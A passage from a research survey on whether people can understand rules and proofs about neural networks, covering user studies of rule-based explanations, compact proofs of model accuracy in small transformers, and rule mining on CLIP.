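Mined properties are simpler in some ways. They have no time operators, so people can't misread "until" or "always". A box from the aircraft network is just five ranges and an advisory. But mined properties are still "if this, then that" rules, and Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers did somewhat worse on postconditions that contained an implication. That result was exploratory and only borderline significant.

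The programmers also had to decide whether a rule was true of the code. For a mined property, a proof settles that question, but the reader still has to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable in every case the rule covers. This is like asking whether every plan that obeys a rule wins, and approval bias could affect the answer. A reader who pictures one sensible encounter inside an aircraft box, or sees a few clear 1s that follow the pattern for that digit, may approve the rule without looking for an encounter where the advisory is dangerous or a 7 that the network reads as a 1.

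In another respect, mined properties are much harder to understand than the specifications in the robot studies. Participants in those studies knew what every symbol stood for, because each one referred to a place on the map or a step in time. The neurons in a 491-neuron pattern have no such familiar meaning, and 200 separate pixels have very little. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) argues that pixels are the wrong level for human readers and builds provable explanations from a network's inner features instead. The user studies it cites tested explanations based on typical examples, not provable rules.

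Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that an explanation can teach people where a model draws its boundaries, but cannot show them where the model is wrong unless they bring their own knowledge of the task. A mined rule describes the model's boundary precisely, so by this argument it can help people predict what the model will do even if they know nothing about aircraft. They would need to know about aircraft to find the model's faults.

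PICK's method could carry over to neural networks more easily than the formulas. A verifier can produce an input that meets a rule's precondition, or one on which two rules differ, and a person can judge that input. This should work for aircraft encounters, which an expert can draw. It may fail for digit patterns, because the verifier could return an image that looks like static. Prasad and colleagues require examples that are small, self-contained and easy to assess.

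No published experiment appears to have tested whether properties mined from a neural network improve auditors' judgement. Nor does anyone seem to have repeated either robot study with new participants. The closest experiment on neural networks is a randomised trial in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), in which people did a prediction task with a model's help. Some saw images that highlighted the parts the model relied on, and others saw deliberately faulty highlights. Neither kind significantly changed their accuracy, their trust in the model or their understanding of it. The highlights came with no proof, so the trial doesn't show whether a guaranteed rule would do better.

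The existing studies suggest that the missing experiment should report separately how often people approve good rules and how often they approve bad ones, since a single accuracy figure can hide the fact that a reader approves everything. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned experiment, not yet run, comparing two specification languages. It includes one specification with a deliberately wrong clause and questions that the specification does not answer. Both would suit an experiment on mined rules, as would a rule that no input can meet.

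Finding enough participants may be the hardest part. Borgwardt and colleagues calculated that they needed 158 people to detect a medium-sized difference between three groups, but recruited 63 from a course attended by 447 students. Experts on aircraft collision avoidance are far scarcer, so each would have to judge many rules.

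## Experiments on how long and how abstract a logical explanation can be

Rule length made no significant difference in the first robot study, where even the longest rule was fairly short. Researchers who develop provable explanations still tend to treat length as the main obstacle to understanding. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) write in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* that an explanation with more than nine features is probably too large for people, a limit they credit to the psychologist George Miller. This limit gives researchers a reason to accept explanations that hold only with high probability. In one of their examples, a guaranteed explanation needs 251 features, but a single feature is enough for a probability of 99.9999%.

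### What Miller counted

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments on judgement and immediate memory. In a typical judgement experiment, listeners heard one tone at a time and identified it by number. They never confused two or three tones, but they often made mistakes with five or more. Miller concluded that most people can reliably identify about six pitches, however many the experimenter uses. The number was about five for loudness, four for the saltiness of water, and 10 to 15 for the position of a pointer on a line. Immediate memory holds about seven digits.

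The judgement limit applies only to things that differ in a single respect, so people can still recognise hundreds of faces, which differ in many. The memory limit counts chunks, or meaningful groups, so the twelve digits 911 007 101 123 make only four items for someone who knows these numbers. Miller himself suspected that the recurring sevens were a coincidence, and later estimates of the memory limit are lower and depend on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites estimates of about four chunks in general, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* puts the limit at about three chunks when people cannot silently repeat the items.

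None of these experiments involved a written explanation, which people can reread instead of memorising. It is also unclear what counts as one item, since a hundred pixels that form a stroke might be a single chunk. Nine features may be a sensible limit, but researchers need to test it by giving people rules of different lengths and measuring how well they use them.

### Lines, concepts and repetitions

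Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online. Participants saw an input, a recommendation and a short list of if-then rules, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The rules described the meals or medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In one example, an alien is coughing at the weekend. One line of the rules defines "windy" as checking the news or coughing, and another recommends fruit and grains on windy weekends, so that recommendation is correct.

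The researchers wrote the rules themselves, modeling them on rules that a program might learn. They varied the number of lines (2, 6 or 10), the number of new concepts such as "windy" (1 to 5), and how often a condition reappeared. They also compared rules that defined a concept on its own line with rules that spelled it out wherever it was needed.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 450 more people and added two tasks to the alien-meal experiment. In the simulation task, participants had to work out a suitable meal from the rules. In the counterfactual task, they had to decide whether changing one condition would change the alien's satisfaction with a meal. Both teams excluded people who failed the practice questions, about a quarter of the recruits in the earlier study and more than half in the later one.

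The table shows how many seconds each change added to a correct answer:

| Change to the rules | Checking meals (2018, 600 recruits) | Checking medicines (same study) | Three tasks with meals (450 recruits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 |
| One more item in each recommendation | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of defined | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 |
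| Conditions repeated once more | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 |

Adding new concepts slowed people down the most, and they were faster when the rules had no separate definitions. This surprised both teams, who had expected definitions to make rules easier to follow. A definition adds a line that the reader has to find, but the delay was longer than an extra line would explain.

These results suggest that naming each neuron may not be enough to make activation patterns readable. Narayanan and colleagues compare naming a neuron to introducing a new concept, and the shortened pattern for the digit 1 has 491 neurons. At 4.6 to 8.4 seconds per concept, checking one image against it would take 38 to 69 minutes, even if every neuron had a good name. This is a rough guess, because the experiments stopped at five concepts. A box rule for the aircraft network has five ranges and no new concepts, which is well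 within the lengths that people handled.

Longer explanations seem to have lowered accuracy in the experiments by Narayanan and colleagues, although they conclude that complexity had little effect. They describe the accuracy analysis as a logistic regression, but the coefficients and p-values are consistent with each other only if it was an ordinary linear regression, in which each coefficient is a change in the share of correct answers. In that case, going from two lines to ten lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points for meals and 14 for medicines. Only the drop for medicines is still significant after correcting for the number of tests. Each new concept raised accuracy by about four points for medicines. The researchers suggest that harder rules may sometimes make people read more carefully.

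Lage and colleagues found no effect of length on accuracy. Neither study could have detected a limit at nine, because each tested only three lengths and assumed that every additional line had the same effect.

The type of question made a much bigger difference to accuracy. Counterfactual questions took 14 to 20 seconds longer than simulation questions. They also cut the odds of a correct answer by about half in two of the three experiments and by four fifths in the third. Lack of practice can't explain this, since participants always answered the counterfactual question last, after two others with the same logical structure.

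Auditors also ask counterfactual questions, such as whether the aircraft network would still advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder flew a little faster. They can answer these from a mined property only if the changed input still meets the precondition, because outside that region the output may or may not change. In the small example network, the input (1, 0) lies outside the wedge, but the network still assigns it to class 1. The alien rules were easier to use for such questions because they always specified what the alien wanted.

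### Grouping details and leaving them out

People saved time without definitions, which suggests grouping details without naming the group. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested this and a second way of simplifying a rule. In its example, a flower has a scent if it is spiky, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. It needs water if it grows in water or in mud. The first method, clustering, merges the two habitats into "water or mud". The second, removal, drops "spiky" because every flower under consideration is spiky.

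The researchers recruited 99 people online (although the reported group sizes add up to 97) and showed them explanations that were full, clustered, with details removed, or both clustered and with details removed. Participants saw two examples with explanations for each of three kinds of organism (flowers, mushrooms and cacti), then classified six new examples of each kind without help.

People made significantly fewer mistakes after clustered explanations than after full ones, whether or not the clustered explanations also left out details. Leaving out details without clustering did not significantly improve accuracy. The researchers conclude that leaving out details reduces effort, but the evidence for that is indirect. People who saw clustered explanations that left out details answered significantly faster than those who saw full or only clustered explanations. However, the researchers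 report no significant time saving for the 15 people whose explanations left out details without clustering. The overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049), so the study needs repeating with larger groups.

Removal can change a rule's answers in ways that this experiment could not reveal. The shortened rule is guaranteed to agree with the full one only on a fixed list of cases, and Saribatur and colleagues included all the test examples in that list. Under the full rule, a flower without spikes never has a scent, but the shortened rule may give it one. Similarly, a neuron might be dropped from an activation pattern because all recorded inputs agree on it, without using the verifier to check that the rule still holds. Clustering does not change any answers in this example, since water and mud have the same effect on every flower. A program that simplifies mined rules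 for human readers should therefore have a verifier confirm each removal, or add the assumption to the rule ("for spiky flowers").

### What people find convincing

It isn't even clear that people prefer short rules. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people about rules that programs had learned from data. In 1,002 of these judgements, participants compared a short rule with a longer one that was about equally general, and chose the more plausible. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its odour alone, while the longer rule listed its gills, stalk, ring and spore colour.

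People tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms (rank correlation 0.37) and about the quality of life in cities (0.20). For films and traffic accidents, length made no difference to their preference.

Some of this preference came from misreading the word "and". The researchers repeated the mushroom and city tests with additional screening questions that included a rule with contradictory conditions. The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. A rule with contradictory conditions is a vacuous property in plain English, like the printed aircraft rule with impossible limits on θ. Many people apparently don't notice such contradictions, even when the subject is familiar.

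In another test, participants also learned how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. For instance, one rule was right for 518 of 995 films and the competing rule for 29 of 55. People favoured rules with a higher share of correct cases but paid no attention to the number of cases. This is a problem for mined properties because a proved rule is right in every case it covers, so the number of cases, called its support, is what separates a useful rule from a trivial one.

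Fürnkranz and colleagues measured only how convincing the rules were, and told participants they did not have to check whether the rules were correct. They distinguish plausibility, how readily someone accepts a rule, from comprehensibility, how accurately someone applies it. Participants' choices between mushroom rules do not show whether people would apply the longer rule more accurately.

### Predicting a model after seeing its explanations

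Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, measured both in the same people. They asked 36 students with a background in computer science to predict whether a detector would classify a text as written by a person or by a machine. Participants first looked at some of the detector's decisions and predicted its answers for a second set of texts. They then saw explanations for the decisions in the first set and predicted the answers for the second set again.

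Each participant saw one kind of explanation. Anchors gave short if-then rules, such as "if the text contains the word 'delve', the detector will usually label it 'machine'". LIME showed the ten words that most influenced a decision, and SHAP gave every word a score. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanations helped them understand why the detector made its decisions.

| Explanation | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after | Rating |
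|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |

Only the drop after LIME was significant, yet LIME got the best ratings. In an automated test, the word LIME ranked highest was no more likely than a random word to come from the part of the text that matched the detector's answer. Participants may therefore have learned the wrong clues from a display that looked helpful.

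The Anchors result is weak evidence about short rules. The method often failed to finish within an hour, so the researchers lowered the required reliability from the usual 95% to 75%, and people would probably learn little from rules that may be wrong a quarter of the time. The study also had no group that repeated the predictions without seeing explanations, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to the changes.

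People can also dislike explanations that don't make their predictions worse. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, had 127 people predict whether an app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. Some saw counterfactual explanations (for example, that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit), some saw causal ones ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and some saw only the app's decision. The three groups were right 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% of the time, respectively, and only the difference between counterfactual explanations and none was significant. Participants rated causal explanations lowest for satisfaction and trust, significantly below counterfactual ones.

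Participants improved with practice when they had to consider the drinker's sex or whether the drinker had eaten, but not when they had to consider weight, units of alcohol or drinking time. This was true for every type of explanation. Quantities on a continuous scale seem harder to learn about than categories, and the aircraft rules consist entirely of distances, angles and speeds. Experts who work with these quantities every day may do better than the volunteers in this study.

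### Finding a fault

An auditor who can predict a model perfectly may still miss its faults, such as a 7 that the digit network reads as a 1. Schoenegger and colleagues told participants to predict the detector's answer, not to guess who had written the text. Their results therefore don't show whether explanations help people catch a detector that wrongly accuses a student of cheating.

Narayanan and colleagues describe a test they did not run, which they call "safety". A person gets the input, the output, the explanation and some facts about the world, and has to recognise when the system is about to make a mistake. They think researchers ultimately care about tasks of this kind, but they chose a simpler one because it is difficult to ensure that all participants know the same things about the world. They made the questions about aliens so that all participants would be equally ignorant.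 As a result, participants could notice that a recommendation contradicted the rules, but not that the rules themselves were bad for the alien.

None of the experiments with aliens, flowers, mushrooms, text detectors or drinkers measured whether people found faults in a model. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier study of an insulin-dose app that came closer. People who saw rule-based explanations felt they understood the app better, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow it even when it was wrong. Warren and colleagues also cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test with users.

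The programmers who judged machine-written postconditions did have to find faults, but they could compare each postcondition with a short function whose purpose they understood. A similar experiment on mined properties would need a network whose faults the researchers already know.

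## A small transformer: how understanding shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) first figured out how a small network computes its answers, then used that knowledge to prove that it answers correctly on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. In property mining, by contrast, a program first extracts and proves a rule, and a person then tries to understand it.

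They did this because a proof can test an explanation of how a network works. Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most of this computation and still prove an accuracy close to the real one. A short proof of high accuracy is therefore evidence that the explanation is right. The search for such explanations in a network's weights and internal activity is called mechanistic interpretability.

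### Finding the largest of four numbers

The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It is a tiny transformer, the type of network behind language models, with one layer, about 8,300 weights and no ReLU neurons. Its main component, attention, scores each of the four numbers and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The conversion is exponential, so one extra point of score multiplies a number's share, relative to the others, by about 2.7. The network then mixes information from the four numbers in these proportions. A separate path carries the last number to the output, bypassing attention. Together, the two paths produce a score for each of the 64 possible answers.

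Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of the transformer from different random starting weights, each on less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. On average, the copies answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

According to their explanation, the network gives exponentially more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one adds about 1.24 points to its attention score, so 50 gets 3.4 times as much attention as 49, 12 times as much as 48 and over 200,000 times as much as 40. If one number gets all the attention, the network scores it about 22 points above the average alternative. The order of the numbers and the direct path hardly matter, and accuracy stayed practically the same when the researchers removed the effect of order on attention. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest of four random numbers is that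 small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

Unlike a list of 491 neurons, this explanation lets a person predict the network's answers and guess where it will fail. If the numbers are 50, 49, 49 and 49, the average values above put 53% of the attention on 50 and 47% on the three 49s together, so the answer 50 leads by only about 1.5 points. The direct path typically contributes around 2.5 points, which could reverse that lead. With 50, 10, 20 and 30, the lead is almost 22 points.

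### How each insight removes cases

A program computes the lower bound by going through groups of sequences. It counts a group only if it can show that the network is right on every sequence in it. Each counted group works like a mined property whose postcondition is "the network outputs the largest number", and the bound is the total coverage of these properties. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. Like many verifiers, the program treats the computer's arithmetic as exact.

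The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. A weighted average can be no worse than its worst item, so a mixture of two different smaller numbers cannot hurt the result more than the more harmful one would alone. Gross and colleagues prove a version of this argument that also accounts for how attention shares depend on each other. The program then only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes the least favourable order instead of trying every order.

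For example, 7,500 sequences have 50 as their largest number, contain it once and end in 20. The program needs only 50 checks for them, one for each number from 0 to 49 that could appear alongside 50 and 20. If the checks for 48 and 49 fail, it certifies only the 6,912 sequences that contain neither number. In total, it examines about 180,000 cases. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

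Sub-cubic proofs group third numbers together instead of checking each one separately. Attention rises with a number's size whatever the last number is, so a number far below the largest gets almost none. The program can treat all numbers that are at least a chosen distance below the largest as one group, and it assumes that this group gets as much attention and does as much damage as its worst members could. It counts sequences with a number closer to the largest as wrong, even if the network gets them right. If the distance is 3 and the largest number is 50, for example, it counts every sequence that contains 48 or 49 as wrong.

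Separate worst cases can also be impossible to reach together. Suppose one part of a network adds y points to a score and another part subtracts y points, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. But a program that analyzes each part separately computes a worst case of 0 for the first (at y = 0) and −10 for the second (at y = 10), which gives a worst case of −10 for the total. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this error by moving the average effect of one part into the other before they compute the worst cases.

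They also simplified the table of attention scores, which has 4,096 entries, one for each combination of last number and attended number. One pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 600 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the table. A proof can use this pattern alone if it also bounds everything left over.

### What a shorter proof costs

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each network. These are typical results, with accuracies averaged over the 151 copies:

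| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Attention reduced to one pattern, careful error bound | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Attention reduced to one pattern, simple error bound | 2^22 | 28.4% | 2^12 |
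| Attention and direct path both reduced, simple error bound | 2^22 | 0.0003% | 2^13 |

The cubic proof loses less than five percentage points and needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force. The real reduction is probably smaller, because the brute-force estimate is eight million operations per sequence, roughly a hundred times what a network of this size should need. Even with that correction, the cubic proof would be more than ten thousand times shorter than brute force. The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter but loses 25 more points.

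The bound in the last row is practically vacuous, since it certifies only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably sequences that repeat one number four times. There are 64 such sequences, and the network copies the seven smallest numbers poorly, which leaves 57.

With four numbers, brute force is feasible and gives the exact accuracy, so a shorter proof is unnecessary. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, 2^70 times as many as training the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof still gave a lower bound of 88.4% on accuracy in under two minutes. An auditor who only wants the average accuracy could instead test a random sample, which is how the researchers estimated the true accuracy at 99.5%.

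Unlike a sample, the proof identifies groups of sequences on which the network cannot fail. Gross and colleagues point out that reweighting these groups therefore gives a bound for any other mix of inputs. If the inputs in use were mostly close calls such as 50, 49, 49 and 49, that bound could be very low.

### Counting what is left unexplained

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting its unexplained dimensions. These are the values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the proof is right about its structure. A brute-force proof leaves all 64 answer scores unexplained for each of the 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion values (2^30). The cubic proof splits the network into three tables of 64 by 64 entries, for attention, copying and the direct path, and two small tables for the effects of position.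 That leaves 12,800 entries to look up, which rounds to 2^14.

Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter, although the researchers call this relationship only suggestive. The measure also makes the understanding look more complete than it is, because even the sub-cubic proof leaves roughly as many values unexplained as the network has weights (about 8,300). The explanation is much shorter than a list of all the answers but hardly shorter than the weights.

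The researchers know that the network copies the number it attends to, but not how it does this for 64 numbers with an internal signal of only 32 values. They could not find a way to bound this step that takes little computation, so all their proofs have to compute the full copying table.

Among proofs of the same type, the researchers found tighter bounds for networks whose attention came closer to the single pattern, which also supports the link between proofs and understanding. The explanation was more accurate for these networks, so less was lost in the proof. Across all types of proof, however, more understanding went with looser bounds, because each simplification discards something true about the network. We therefore can't judge an explanation well from a bound unless we also know how short the proof is.

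### Why small errors become large ones

The attention table is the product of four smaller tables of weights. The shortest proofs avoid multiplying these in full by keeping only the main patterns of each table and treating the rest as error. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, this error changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by one adds about 7 points to these scores, compared with 1.24 after they are rescaled. The error is therefore at most about a quarter of the effect of raising a number by one, which hardly matters.

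But the researchers can calculate the 1.85 only by multiplying the tables, which a short proof has to avoid. Without multiplying them, they can only calculate the most each remainder could stretch a signal, which is about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4 times. The product is about 30, and comparing two scores multiplies it by another 1.4, which gives a bound of about 43. This is six steps, and 23 times the true error. With this bound alone, a proof could not rule out that the network pays more attention to 45 than to 50.

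The bound is so loose because it allows for the worst possible combination. For the error to reach 43, the signal that the first remainder stretches most would have to come out as exactly the signal that the second stretches most, and so on through all four. This is very unlikely, but a proof has to rule it out, and nobody knows a short argument that does. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors, and they suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation for why such errors stay small. Every additional layer multiplies the bound again, so a deep network can easily have a vacuous bound. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case, which would not be proofs.

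### Does the proof teach anything?

Gross and colleagues argue that short proofs also provide understanding. For instance, replacing every row of the direct path's table with the average row barely changed their bound. A reader of that proof learns that the direct path hardly depends on the last number. But this detail is minor and also visible in a plot of the table. The important discovery, that the network attends to large numbers and copies them, came from ordinary inspection of the weights before any proof existed. The researchers concede that their proofs "did not lead to qualitatively novel insights".

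These proofs therefore mostly measure how good an explanation is once a person already has one. This is still useful for auditing, because a developer could hand over an explanation and a proof, and the auditor could run the program on the weights without having to trust the developer. The general argument behind each program holds for every network of this design, so a wrong explanation can loosen the bound but never make it false. The method needs a clear definition of the right answer, which exists for the largest of four numbers but not for handwritten digits. Gross and colleagues did not test whether their explanation helps anyone outside the team predict the network's behavior or find its faults.

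### Failed proofs that exposed a gap

Proofs were more instructive for networks that combine rearrangements. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and each network receives two of these rearrangements and has to predict the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in conflicting ways. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer and found a symmetry that both teams had missed.

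Their proof first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry, the right answer leads by the same margin for every input, so one run of the idealised network is enough to check all 14,400 pairs. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right.

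The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. The proved accuracy was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but it was zero for about half, which brought the average to 50.4%. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations gave a proved accuracy of zero for every network.

When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many did not work as expected. Some, for example, lacked terms that the explanation requires. The 55 networks without such deviations had an average bound of 91.7%. The researchers say they discovered the gaps in their understanding by trying and failing to prove good bounds. They could tell from the failures which networks to look at again, but they still had to work out what was different about them.

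A bad bound is much weaker evidence about an explanation than a good one, because a good explanation can be translated badly into a proof. The earlier explanation that scored zero contains correct observations about individual neurons. The usual alternative is to change parts of a network and check whether its behaviour changes as expected, but this can support a wrong explanation. When Wu and colleagues ran such tests on a network that could not work as the earlier explanation claimed, the results still favoured that explanation.

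In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four approaches to mechanistic interpretability. They consider compact proofs promising because this approach assesses many qualities of a good explanation, including accuracy and simplicity. Jaburi also worked on the rearrangement study, so their view is not independent.

### Adding ReLU neurons

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to a transformer with a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The transformer adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and starts again from 0 after 58, like a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, but had checked what the ReLU layer does only by running every input through it.

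Yip and colleagues discovered that each neuron acts like a thin rectangle in an approximate calculation of the area under a curve. The exact area is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π, a and b are the two inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few fixed frequencies. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

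This allowed them to bound the layer's error for all inputs without running any of them. For the four frequencies in their main network, the proved bound was 48% to 70% of the average size of the exact result, depending on the frequency, while the true error was only 3% to 5%. The bound is loose because the proof doesn't account for how much the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel out. It also doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy for the network, because it covers only the ReLU layer's calculation and an error of 70% could easily change the answer. The explanation fitted many other networks too. Of 151 networks with different starting weights, 100 had the expected match between input and output frequencies in every neuron.

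### Proofs for larger networks

All these proofs required people to work out an explanation and turn it into a program by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a program could in principle build the proof from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers as a short list of features. The proof moves through the network one layer at a time:

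error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

where K is the most that the layer can amplify a difference. If K is 2 in every layer, an error of 1 after the first layer can grow to 8 by the fourth, even if no new errors occur. The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The bound was vacuous for the whole model, although it was not vacuous within a single layer of neurons. They expect better ways of splitting up the computation to reduce the error.

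The idea of estimating the typical case goes back to a 2022 paper from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that also funded the study by Gross and colleagues. The center developed the idea further in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which shows that a program can estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. The program calculates summary statistics of the neurons' activity, such as averages and variances, and updates them layer by layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this was more accurate than random sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But these networks had random weights, and their inputs followed a simple known distribution. An auditor would need the method to work on trained networks and realistic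 inputs, and would still get an estimate instead of a guarantee.

Other researchers change the network to make it easier to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that attempts to find provable explanations in trained transformers failed. It instead builds small circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, in a form that lets a solver check whether a short symbolic explanation describes them exactly. Like training a network to give short reasons, this works only if the developer does it.

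*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs still work only on small models, as does a related method in which a verifier proves that a circuit behaves like the whole network. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) could prove only how closely simplified stand-ins match individual layers of language models, because verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model.

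## Mining rules from large models: a vision-language test and what language models would need

Verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model, but the first half of property mining does not need a verifier. A program can record the neuron activations of a network of any size and fit a decision tree to them. In 2025 Gopinath and colleagues did this with CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well a caption fits an image. CLIP is much larger than the aircraft and digit networks they had mined before.

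### Rules for when CLIP is right

CLIP learned from pairs of images and texts. To classify an image, a person supplies captions, such as "a car" and "a truck", and takes the one that CLIP rates as the best fit. Gopinath and colleagues tested CLIP on 5,173 images of cars and trucks, and it classified 98.12% of them correctly. They then looked for rules that show when its answer is right and when it is wrong, using 400 images that it got right and 97 that it got wrong, which is nearly all its mistakes in the collection.

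CLIP divides an image into 256 squares and describes each square, as well as the whole image, with 1,024 numbers, so each layer produces 263,168 values per image. Recording the 18th layer's values for all the images took 262 seconds, and the tool Prophecy then found the rules in 81 seconds. These times suggest that speed is not the obstacle to mining large models.

The rule for right answers has six conditions, including that value number 139,445 is above −1.788. The rule for wrong answers has three, including that the same value is at most −1.788. In the table, precision is the share of covered images for which the rule's conclusion is true. Recall is the share of all right (or all wrong) answers that the rule covers.

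| Rule | Training images covered | Training precision | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CLIP is right" | 277 | 100% | 66.99% | 69.00% |
| "CLIP is wrong" | 21 | 100% | 36.36% | 8.16% |

Gopinath and colleagues write that the rules "show potential in capturing the logic that impacts VLM behavior" (a VLM is a vision-language model). They do not compare the rules' precision with CLIP's overall accuracy on the test images, but we can work out that accuracy from their percentages. The first rule covers 277 training images, or 92.33% of CLIP's right answers in training, so there were 300 right answers in training and 100 in testing. The second rule covers 21 training images, or 43.75% of the wrong answers, so there were 48 wrong answers in training and 49 in testing. The first rule's test recall of 69% therefore means 69 images, and its precision of 66.99% means it covered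 103 test images in total.

CLIP was right on 69 of the 103 images that the rule covered (67%) and on 100 of all 149 test images (also 67%). The rule covers 69% of the images that CLIP got right and 69% of those it got wrong (34 of 49), so it does not separate the two groups. The rule for wrong answers does not do meaningfully better, since it covers four of the 49 wrong answers (8%) and seven of the 100 right ones (7%).

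The rules' perfect precision in training is not evidence for them, because the tool discards every decision-tree path with mixed outcomes. With so many values to choose from, it can easily find perfect rules by luck. If there were only ten images and each of the 263,168 values were as random as a coin toss, each value would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten outcomes, so about 257 would do so. The real training set had 348 images, which makes a lucky match on a single value much rarer, but a tree can combine several values and keep splitting until each group contains only one outcome.

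In an appendix, Gopinath and colleagues try to improve the rules by separating cars from trucks, which gives four outcomes instead of two. The rule for correctly classified cars covers 44 test images, of which 26 are cars that CLIP got right. The rule for correctly classified trucks is right for 27 of 46. Both rules are right about 59% of the time, well above the 34% of test images that each group makes up. But these rules may have learned only to tell cars from trucks, which anyone can see in the picture. CLIP was right on 50 of the 71 test cars (70%) and 50 of the 78 test trucks (64%), so a person who knew only the vehicle type could predict CLIP's success better than the rules do.

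The paper reports no proof for any of the CLIP rules, so they remain candidates. It does report its test results, and without them no one could check the rules. An auditor who receives mined rules should ask for the same two numbers, the rule's precision on new data and the precision without a rule.

### Units that a person could name

Even an accurate rule about value 139,445 would be hard to use. If the tool numbers the values square by square, this one describes a 14-by-14-pixel square near the middle of the image, which might show a door in one photograph and a wheel in the next.

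*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that the variables a network computes with are generally not its neurons. Researchers have to discover these variables, much as physicists had to discover particles that nobody can see. The most popular candidates are sparse features, such as those a crosscoder learns, which people can often label from the inputs that activate them most strongly. A rule built from such features could be short and readable.

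However, these features describe a network's activity only approximately. If someone proves a rule using this approximation, the rule is true of a slightly different network. It carries over to the real one only if a proof shows that the omitted activity is too small to change the answer, and structureless errors can make such a proof fail even if their real effect is tiny. A verifier also checks only a feature's numerical value, not its label, and a feature that people call "truck" may respond to buses too.

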